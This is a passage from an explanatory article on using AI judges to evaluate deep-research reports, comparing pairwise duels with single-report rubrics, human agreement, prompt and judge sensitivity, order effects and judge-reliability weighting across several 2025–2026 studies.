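Several of the researchers work for Meituan, the Chinese company that makes LongCat, and some of them helped write its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). In that report, LongCat scores higher than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on all three of the older benchmarks. Its lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is only 0.30 points, and ChatGPT leads by 0.55 points on Meituan's in-house test. ChatGPT was running an older model in those comparisons, but these gaps are too small to show reliably which of the two is better.

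### Eighty pairs and one human reviewer

For the test against human preferences, a reviewer from the project team read 80 pairs of reports from the seven-system run, two pairs for each task. The reviewer chose one report from each pair or called a tie, without knowing which systems had written the reports or what the judge had decided. Wu and colleagues then counted how often each automated method agreed with the reviewer.

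| Method | Pairs matched, of 80 | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-report criteria and pair guidelines together | 69 | 86.25% | 77.50–93.75% |
| One direct comparison of the full reports | 67 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% |
| Pair guidelines only | 66 | 82.50% | not given |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.50% |
| Single-report criteria only | 62 | 77.50% | not given |
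| The older benchmarks' own scoring methods | 51 | 63.75% | 52.50–73.75% |

Pair guidelines judged four more pairs correctly than single-report criteria did, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. Only pairs that one method got right and the other got wrong help show which method is better. If there were just four such pairs, all favouring the guidelines, two equally good methods would still produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. If there were more than four, some must have favoured the single-report criteria, and the evidence would be weaker.

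The combined method got two more pairs right than the direct comparison, a lead too small to show that it is better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.75 points in favour of the direct comparison to 8.75 points in favour of the combined method. The combined method's lead of seven pairs over single-report criteria is borderline. It would pass the usual 5% test only if the single-report criteria got right no more than one pair that the combined method got wrong. The only clear difference is with the older benchmarks' methods, which got 18 fewer pairs right than the combined method. Some of that gap may come from the judge, since the older methods did not all use GPT-5.5.

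The comparison between pairwise and single-report scoring would be unfair even with a larger sample, because the two methods cover different qualities. The single-report criteria deal mainly with Responsiveness and Evidence, while the pairwise guidelines leave out Responsiveness. The pairwise judge could also use findings from the earlier single-report grading and source checks.

When GPT-5.5 compared two reports directly, reading both in full and giving an overall verdict without maps of claims or task-specific guidelines, it matched only two fewer pairs than the full method. Removing the source checks from the scoring left agreement at 69 pairs. Replacing the maps with summaries and dropping the source checks from the comparisons of content lowered it to 67. For someone who only wants to know which of two reports is better, this sample gives little reason to use the extra steps.

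The extra steps can still correct individual marks. In a task on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini's report described one technology but cited a study of a different one. After the source check found the mismatch, the judge lowered the report's mark on an evidence criterion from 4 to 3. In the duel with a report by DuMate, Baidu's research system, DuMate's advantage on the matching guideline grew from slight to clear.

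Only one person judged the 80 pairs, so there is no rate of agreement between people to use as a ceiling for the methods. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, two lawyers agreed on the same pair of quality levels only 55% of the time. A second reviewer of the 80 pairs might have disagreed with the first on more pairs than the number separating the top methods.

The human reviewer called seven pairs a tie, and the combined method identified none of them. It declares a tie only when two totals are less than one point apart on a 100-point scale. Of the 73 pairs where the reviewer preferred one report, it chose the same report in 69 (95%) and the other report in four. OpenRS probably identified some of the ties, because it did slightly better on a measure that gives ties as much weight as wins, despite agreeing with the reviewer on six fewer pairs overall.

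Agreement was lower on each separate quality than on the overall verdict. It was 78.75% for Reasoning, 72.50% for Synthesis, 67.50% for Readability, 65.00% for Responsiveness and 58.75% for Evidence.

### Reports made better, worse or merely different

The test with edited reports comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Wu and colleagues chose one existing report per task and planned three edits of it, one meant to improve the report, one to make it worse, and one to change it without affecting its quality. Three reviewers assessed each plan. An AI agent called Codex Astra made the edits, and a human review then confirmed that the new versions were as intended.

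Each method scored the original and the edited version. A score increase larger than a set threshold counted as a detected improvement, and a decrease larger than the threshold counted as a detected degradation. Any smaller change counted as "equivalent".

To compare duels with single-report marks, the researchers converted every pair guideline into a criterion that scores one report from 1 to 5. The converted version therefore covers the same qualities as the full method, with the same weights and the same judge, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. The comparison used 119 edited reports because one equivalent version had no score under the older benchmarks' methods.

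| Method | Improvements detected, of 40 | Degradations detected, of 40 | Equivalents recognised, of 39 | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32 (80.0%) | 19 (47.5%) | 26 (66.7%) | 64.7% |
| Guidelines converted to single-report marks | 6 (15.0%) | 14 (35.0%) | 29 (74.4%) | 41.2% |
| RACE | 12 (30.0%) | 20 (50.0%) | 17 (43.6%) | 41.2% |
| The older benchmarks' own scoring methods | 21 (52.5%) | 16 (40.0%) | 6 (15.4%) | 36.1% |

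The full method was right on 77 edited reports and the converted version on 49. A program that always answered "improved" would have been right on 40. The difference of 28 between the full and converted versions is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is far larger than any gap between duels and single-report marks in the test with human preferences.

The converted version got three more equivalent reports right, possibly because its threshold was wider, at 3.34 points compared with 1.70 for the full method. A wider threshold makes "equivalent" a more frequent answer, so the method misses more real changes but is right more often when there are none. Random variation in the marks may be one reason the best threshold was so wide. When the same judge graded the same reports twice in a small pilot, it repeated its exact mark only 81% of the time, and one step on the five-point scale is worth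 25 points on that criterion.

The researchers chose every threshold by trying all the possibilities on these same reports and keeping the one that worked best. All four methods had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour one of them, but each would probably do worse on new reports.

For each pair guideline, the full method also had 22 verdicts for comparing an edited report with its original, while the converted version had two marks. Two of the verdicts came from a duel between the two reports, judged in both orders, and 20 came from duels between one of them and the other five reports on the task. Part of the full method's advantage could come from the number of judgements, as with the school essays that Benton and Gallacher studied. The test also suits duels because an edited report shares more text with its original than reports by different systems usually share with each other,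 so a judge who reads the two side by side can concentrate on what changed.

The edits also favoured the qualities that the full method judges in pairs. The plans left the facts and the range of topics mostly alone and changed the analysis and presentation. Wu and colleagues checked separately whether each method detected the change in the quality that an edit had targeted:

| Target | Full method | Converted to single-report marks |
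|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Reasoning | 32 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Responsiveness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The full method has 20 more correct verdicts in this table, and 15 of them concern Readability. Comparing reports side by side seems to make an AI judge much better at noticing clearer or clumsier writing. For reasoning, the main reason to compare research reports, the gain is five verdicts out of 56.

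Even the full method missed more than half of the degradations, although it caught four fifths of the improvements. A judge that slightly favored the edited text, whatever the edit, would produce the same imbalance.

### What a second text contributes

A duel gives the judge a second text and also makes it choose between the two. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes. They asked eight language models to grade chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, from Bengali to Australian English, for qualities such as fluency and tone. The models graded each answer on a five-point rubric, seeing either one answer at a time or two answers to the same question together. When they saw two, they didn't have to say which was better, and the researchers worked out their preference from the grades.

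When the eight judges graded one answer at a time, their grades implied the same preference as the human ratings in 41.5% of pairs on average. When they saw both answers, agreement rose to 56.8%. Guessing would give about 33%, since a preference could be a win, a loss or a tie. All eight judges improved, by 10 to 18 percentage points. Showing them three graded examples instead of a second answer raised the average by only 0.2 points.

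The share of grades that exactly matched the human grade improved much less, from 35.9% to 40.2%, and for the smallest Llama model it fell slightly. A judge that reads two answers together can be equally harsh on both and still rank them correctly. Reading a second answer therefore helps a judge more with ranking than with deciding whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

Seeing a second answer also helped judges more than a rubric did. Judges who saw both answers but only the names of the five grades reached 55.8%, compared with 41.5% for judges who saw one answer and a detailed rubric. Adding the rubric for judges who saw both answers raised the result by only about one point.

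The judges did worst at deciding whether an answer was factually right for its locality, both for single answers (28%) and for pairs (40%). *CompareDR* likewise agreed least with its human reviewer on evidence. If two texts contradict each other, a judge may notice that one of them must be wrong without knowing which.

The human raters in *MENLO* saw both answers when they graded, as did the judges that matched their grades better. If the raters had seen one answer at a time, their grades might have been closer to those of single-answer judges. The answers averaged about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), much shorter than research reports.

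Still, Whitehouse and colleagues show that judges can gain a good deal from seeing a second text, even when they don't have to choose between the two. This may also explain part of the full method's advantage in *CompareDR*. However, RACE also shows its judge a second report, and it judged no more of the edited reports correctly than the converted version did. RACE uses the same reference report every time, so its judge never saw an edited report next to its original. It also used a different judge and different criteria, so the choice of second report is only one possible reason for its weak result.

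### Reversed orders, cycles and other judges

Wu and colleagues measured how much the order of presentation matters by comparing 6,783 verdicts from the seven-system run, each with the verdict on the same two reports and guideline in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 favoured the same report, or called a tie both times, in 91.11% of cases. It reversed the winner in 6.49% and moved between a tie and a winner in the other 2.40%. The two verdicts matched exactly, including the strength of the preference, in 76.10% of cases.

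Presentation order causes only part of this disagreement. In a pilot on ten tasks, GPT-5.5 gave verdicts in the same direction 94.4% of the time when it repeated a duel with nothing changed, and 89.4% when the order changed. Roughly half of the inconsistency between orders would therefore have appeared without changing the order.

After the researchers averaged the two orders, only 34 of 11,305 groups of three reports (0.30%) had circular verdicts like those in *TrustJudge*. A judge that picked winners at random would produce them in 25% of groups. Fitting one strength per report on each guideline is therefore reasonable here, although a consistent judge can still prefer the wrong report.

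The researchers chose GPT-5.5 partly because it reversed itself less often than two other judges. On 20 tasks, its reversal rate was 6.31%, compared with 13.02% for DeepSeek and 15.29% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's ranking of the research systems had a correlation of 1.000 with GPT-5.5's, and Gemini's had a correlation of 0.400.

Those correlations cover only four systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and LongCat. Four systems can finish in 24 different orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.400 can result from one system moving from third place to first while the others keep their order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did place LongCat above both ChatGPT and Claude. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 had a perfect correlation overall, but their rankings on individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.800. None of these correlations measures how much the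 order of all nine systems would change with a different judge.

### The cost of comparing everything

Evaluating the nine systems used at least 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. GPT-5.5 used 581 million, and DeepSeek's source checks used 108 million. These totals include repeated attempts and leave out 1,422 requests of unrecorded size, so they are only a rough guide to what a fresh run would use. They also exclude the tokens used to write the reports.

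Skipping some duels would save tokens. To see whether a new system needs to duel every existing one, Wu and colleagues returned to the seven-system run. They removed one system at a time and added it back with duels against only some of the other six on each task, weighting those duels more heavily to make up for the missing ones. They repeated this 100 times for each system and each number of opponents.

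| Opponents per task | New pairs of reports | Estimated tokens saved | Average error in total score | Same rank as with all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80% | 0.73 points | 90.7% |
| 2 | 80 | 64% | 0.32 points | 93.1% |
| 3 | 120 | 48% | 0.19 points | 96.1% |
| 6 | 240 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

With two opponents instead of six, the newcomer's score was off by about a third of a point on average. Without the extra weight, the error was twice as large. Both errors are measured against the score from the full set of duels, which has errors of its own.

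With two opponents per task, five of the seven systems received the correct rank in every trial, but Claude did so in only 74% of trials and LongCat in 78%. Their totals in the seven-system run were 68.32 and 68.77, less than half a point apart. The top two systems in the nine-system ranking, ChatGPT and LongCat, are almost exactly as close. Two opponents per task are enough to place a new system among clearly stronger and weaker ones, but ranking systems this close requires more duels, and probably more tasks.

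## Changing the judge, the prompt or the rubric

The main *CompareDR* ranking comes from one AI judge, GPT-5.5, using one set of guidelines. Wu and colleagues also tried two other judges on four of the systems. One judge's ranking agreed with GPT-5.5's, and the other's differed considerably. A different human expert, a reworded prompt or a stricter rubric can also change a result. These effects matter most when the systems are close in quality.

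### Experts who agree about half the time

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, checked an automatic benchmark against human experts. The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, comes from the researchers' own employer, the Allen Institute for AI. It contains 200 computer science questions from real users. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report alone on four measures and averages them:

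- answer recall, the share of necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, judged reports from six systems. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports gives three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair.

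The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. This figure counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving such pairs half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but it could raise it to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit, which would mean that the experts named opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether the two reports differed enough to name a winner.

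The automatic scores matched the experts' preferences in 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts matched each other. When both experts agreed, the scores matched them 62.4% of the time.

### Whole systems and single reports

Hwang and colleagues also compared the automatic and human rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, the correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.40 therefore means that the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

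| | All pairs | Pairs on which both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, came second on the automatic scores and fifth with the experts. The researchers had converted all reports to one format so that style would not sway the experts, and they suspect the conversion hurt Elicit's reports.

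Agreement is higher for systems than for reports because averaging over many questions removes much of the noise. Suppose system X beats system Y by 3 points on average, but the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single question, X scores higher only 58% of the time. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 15/√100, or 1.5 points, so X has the higher average 98% of the time.

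A single report has no such average, and rereading it won't correct anything the judge consistently misreads. Averaging also removes some real differences. Y's report on one question may be better, and a reader who needs that one answer wants the verdict to reflect that.

The automatic scores consistently favoured Elicit, so more questions would not have fixed the disagreement over it. The system-level correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because a random order of six systems would reach a correlation of at least 0.40 with the experts' order about 14% of the time. The match was perfect only after the researchers removed the most problematic system and every pair on which the experts disagreed.

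Agreement also depends heavily on which systems are in the pool. For the two systems the experts ranked highest, the experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs, and the automatic scores matched the experts on 43.4%. For the highest- and lowest-ranked systems, the figures were 73.1% and 83.7%. An evaluator can therefore report high agreement with people by including one very weak system.

### What deeper expertise changes

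In two smaller experiments, Hwang and colleagues varied how well the experts knew the subject. In the first, four experts chose 20 benchmark questions in or near their own fields, which gave 60 pairs of reports. In the second, all five experts wrote 25 new questions on subjects they knew very well, which gave 75 pairs. In both, the experts judged the reports on the four measures before ranking them, and each set of three reports took 90 minutes.

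The automatic total matched the experts' overall preferences in 65.0% of pairs on questions near their fields and 57.3% of pairs on their own specialist questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. They may be right, but the 7.7-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, even if we treat every pair as independent. The experiments also differed in their questions and in one of the systems.

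The automatic score for answer recall agreed with experts more often on coverage than on overall preference. It matched near-experts' overall preferences in 25.0% of pairs and their ratings of coverage in 58.3%. For specialists, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. People also choose reports for reasons other than coverage, so a measure of coverage can work reasonably well and still predict overall preferences badly. For the same reason, overall preferences are a poor test of any single item in a rubric.

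The experts' judgements could change too. When they reviewed 151 disagreements with the AI judge over whether a passage was relevant, often with the AI's reasons in front of them, they insisted on their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the AI's answer, while specialists more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

### Partial credit and longer criteria

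Language models generated the ScholarQA-CS2 rubrics, whereas people wrote the ones in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *ResearchRubrics* has 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, with at least 20 per task. One expert drafted each rubric, another asked for revisions, and a third made the final changes. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults.

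The judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). A report's score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ),

where w is the weight and m the mark. In an example about the effects of social media, a report earns 5 points for covering five areas of society and misses 3 points for discussing regulation. It also partly commits a fault worth −4, making sweeping claims without citations. Its score is (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 37.5%.

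Sharma and colleagues also calculated scores with only two levels, counting "partly met" as "not met". The same report then loses no points for the fault it partly committed, and its score rises to 62.5%. Most reports scored lower because they lost partial credit. Average scores fell from 67.7% to 61.5% for Google's deep research system, from 66.4% to 59.7% for OpenAI's and from 56.6% to 48.7% for Perplexity's. The three systems kept the same order.

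Agreement between the three AI judges and nine human graders rose when grading used two levels instead of three, with no partial credit. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which scores how accurately a judge reproduces each type of human verdict and averages those scores. It rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

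Only the part about ambiguity follows from these numbers. Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them, whether or not the distinction was useful. Guessing also scores higher with fewer labels, about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. The experiment measured agreement between people and AI judges on individual criteria and did not test whether partial credit helps separate reports of similar quality.

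The wording of the criteria also mattered. Short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant law, raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with two levels and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three. When a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, macro F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.22, and with two levels it dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. For example, a criterion that asks for one relevant law might seem to require several once expanded.

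### Five ways to prompt a rubric grader

Elaborate instructions also did badly in an experiment at RAND, a US research organisation. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to have a language model grade one text at a time:

- **Single rubric:** the model gets the whole rubric and returns a score in one call.
- **List of items:** the model checks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
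- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading begins.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

The researchers tried these methods with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on four sets of texts that people had already graded. The texts were 235 school essays, 596 AI replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The measure was the average distance between the AI's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. Averaged over the five models, the errors were:

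| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had or tied for the lowest error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default and report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with two weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus. Those graders also used the single-rubric prompt, so the reported reduction measures the benefit of a better judge. The table shows the benefit of a simpler prompt, which ranges from less than one point to more than 30.

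Some of the elaborate prompts failed outright. After metaprompting, four of the five models had nearly identical errors of about 44% on harmful requests, so the rewritten rubric, not the models, was probably at fault. Prompt optimisation may have done badly because the artificial examples did not resemble the real texts.

The biology answers are the closest match to a research report with a 20-item rubric, since each had its own list of up to 22 items. On these answers, the item list did better on average than the single rubric. The gain came from the three smaller models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

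RAND's measure also counts it as error when a judge scores everything too low by the same amount, although this doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking matters more for a tournament. Dev and colleagues also did not test duels.

### Rewording the question in a duel

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested duels. They gave 25 AI judges the same items under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction exactly, because a judge can change its answer even when the instruction stays the same. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between the two wordings.

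| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, grouped into high and low | 2 | 7.4 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 2 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two chatbot replies | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 points |

Rewording disturbed ratings much more than duels, though about three fifths of the loss on the ratings came from their having more possible answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) also found absolute scores sensitive to small changes. Leaving the list of valid scores out of a prompt moved about 30% of the scores by one point.

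The averages for duels combine very different results from individual judges. On chatbot replies, Meta's Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1 points of agreement, while Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.4. Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the average loss in either kind of duel exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance.

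The chatbot duels were also fairly easy, because they included only pairs for which at least two people had voted and a clear majority preferred one reply. Rewording would probably change more verdicts on pairs of long reports of nearly equal quality.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Bellibatlu et al., 2026) found a larger effect in a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini as judges. One prompt asked for a comparison of overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The other told the judge to think step by step about which response better satisfied the user's request. Each judge repeated its verdicts 50 times per question, and changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The experiment used only a dozen questions, and the prompts differed in more than phrasing, because only one listed qualities to consider. Evaluators often make changes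 of this kind when they mean only to reword a prompt.

### A second AI judge

Changing the judge can affect the results more than changing the prompt does. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, rank ten language models on 500 user questions. Each judge compared every model's answers with those of one fixed model. Kendall correlations between the judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, so any two judges ordered between 3 and 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking.

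Ayyagari also listed 15 results expected from companies' product tiers and public rankings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Of the four that no longer held, three failed because at least one Claude judge preferred the other model, and one because a single run out of ten came out differently.

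One of the disputed results was Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Only Gemini, acting as a judge, ranked Gemini higher, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini could be favoring its own writing, or the judges could differ in how they treat answers that were cut short by a length limit.

Hwang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because changing the AI judge made little difference to their results. With six different models as judges, the automatic scores matched the experts' preferences for 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. But two judges can each match the experts on about half the pairs while making different mistakes, so similar average agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that the judges would rank the systems in the same order.

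### Estimating each judge's reliability from the duels

When judges disagree, an evaluator can average their verdicts, but that gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. BT-sigma, which Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, introduced, tries to work out from the duels alone how far to trust each judge. It adds one number per judge, σ, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)).

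Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two texts on a logarithmic scale. If σ is 1, this is the ordinary model. A judge with a smaller σ responds more sharply to differences in strength. If one text is stronger by 1, the judge should prefer it with a probability of 88% when σ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 62% when it is 2.

The method uses the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, not just its final choice. It averages the probabilities from both orders of presentation, then looks for the strengths and values of σ that together best fit all the judges' probabilities. Judges whose preferences fit a single ranking get a small σ and more influence over the result. With only one judge, we could learn nothing from σ, because doubling σ and all the strengths would leave every probability unchanged.

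Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight small open models as judges. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings on summaries, chatbot replies and search results:

| Method | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model, all judges equal | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
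| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Best single judge, Gemma 2 9B | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.453 |

BT-sigma beat simple averaging by 0.033 to 0.053. On summaries and chatbot replies, about three quarters of that gain came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and the rest came from the reliability estimates. The search results cover only seven questions because the researchers dropped 14 on which the judges' preferences were close to random.

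The best single judge did as well as the weighted panel on summaries and better on chatbot replies. An evaluator would need human ratings to know which judge was best, but BT-sigma gives a useful hint without them. Judges with a smaller σ tended to agree better with people, with correlations of 0.72 on summaries and 0.67 on chatbot replies.

Still, σ measures consistency more directly than accuracy. Its correlation with how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) was 0.90 on summaries and 0.93 on chatbot replies. A judge that always picks the longer text never produces a cycle. If six of eight judges did this, the fitted order would largely follow length, and the two that judged the content could get a large σ for disagreeing. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct one.

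Shared errors of this kind are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better until the researchers accounted for shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

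### A check that evaluators can run

Ayyagari proposes that published rankings include at least five runs per judge, results from more than one judge, and a note of which neighbouring places the data can't separate. A smaller check, which can reveal much of the same information, is to repeat the tournament with a second judge and with a reworded prompt, keeping the reports, pairs and presentation orders the same.

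The second judge should come from a different company, preferably one with no system in the tournament. The reworded prompt should call for the same decision. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes other variants, such as a strict version under which any material error is grounds for rejecting a response. That version changes the standard as well as the wording, so it belongs in a separate run.

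The evaluator also needs one exact repeat of the original run. Without it, ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the new judge or prompt. For the six bus reports, the five runs might produce these rankings:

| Run | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First judge, original prompt | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| First judge, original prompt again | A, B, D, C, E, F |
| First judge, reworded prompt | A, B, C, D, E, F |
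| Second judge, original prompt | B, A, C, D, E, F |
| Second judge, reworded prompt | B, A, D, C, E, F |

C and D swapped places when nothing else had changed, so these duels can't show which is better, though more duels with the same judge might. A and B kept their places in all three runs with the first judge and swapped in both runs with the second. More duels with the first judge would only confirm that judge's preference, so the evaluator should ask people to compare A and B, or publish both results. If the evaluator publishes both, the ranking would list A and B as joint first, with a note on which judge preferred which, followed by C and D as joint third, E fifth and F sixth.

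E and F kept their places throughout, but both judges could share a bias against them. Having people judge a few duels between reports from different parts of the ranking would help to test for that. When the aim is to rank systems, the evaluator should also resample the questions. In Ayyagari's tournament, when the data couldn't separate neighbours in the ranking, the limited sample of questions was usually the reason.

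Running the 90-duel bus tournament four more times takes 360 duels. Rerunning only the five neighbouring pairs, in both orders with three trials each, takes 30 duels per run, or 120 in all. This smaller version would catch the swaps between A and B and between C and D, but it could miss a report that a second judge would move by several places.

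## Repeating a duel and swapping the order of the reports

In the five-run check on the bus reports, C and D swapped places between two runs with the same judge, prompt and reports. Random variation in the judge's output can cause this, and so can the order in which the judge reads the two reports. An evaluator can repeat each duel to average out the random variation and swap the order of the reports to balance its effect. Both require extra judge calls, which could instead go to more questions or a second judge.

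### Fifty verdicts on each pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), by Abel Yagubyan, measures how often a judge contradicts itself, using 29 questions on subjects such as writing, coding, maths and ethics. Each question has two good answers, one by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and one by the larger GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer alone 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Both judges are small, old models, which OpenAI released in July 2024 and April 2025 respectively, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

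Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but most of the flips came from a minority of questions. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 14. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict was a tie.

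The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge's verdicts on a question split 80 to 20, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Applying this calculation to each question shows that two runs of either judge would disagree on at least 18% of questions on average.

These judges ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Lowering it to 0 cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Ayyagari ran all four judges at temperature 0 and also found some inconsistency. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark and on up to about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is that cloud servers process requests in changing batches, which alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic, but Ayyagari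 did not test this.

Inconsistent verdicts don't always change a ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, roughly half of the pairs of runs differed in their top three or top five.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so the flip rates combine chance with any effect of order. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would have a flip rate near 50%, even though chance played no part in its choices. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini, as judge, favoured "response A" on 21 of 29 questions, and treats this as a bias toward the answer shown first. But response A always came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge may have been favouring its own writing.

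### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

The same judges gave the two answers almost equal scores. On the 10-point scale, the answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. Yet in duels the judges still picked winners, often the same one every time. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate very small differences.

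Two things weaken the evidence for that conclusion. The prompt allowed a tie, so the judges did not have to pick a winner. The significance test also measured only whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions. If GPT-4o had clearly won about half the questions and GPT-4o mini the rest, the test could have found no significant difference even though the difference on each question was real.

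A test on each question would have been more relevant. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The difference between two averages of 50 scores therefore has a standard error of 0.60 × √(2/50), or 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three standard errors, which is large enough to detect, while a gap of 0.19 is about 1.6. The scale also left little room for differences, since the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

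If A wins 48 of 50 duels against B, the judge consistently prefers A, but A may be only slightly better. A single score would probably miss such a small difference, because its 95% margin of error in this study was ±1.2 points.

### What a majority vote adds

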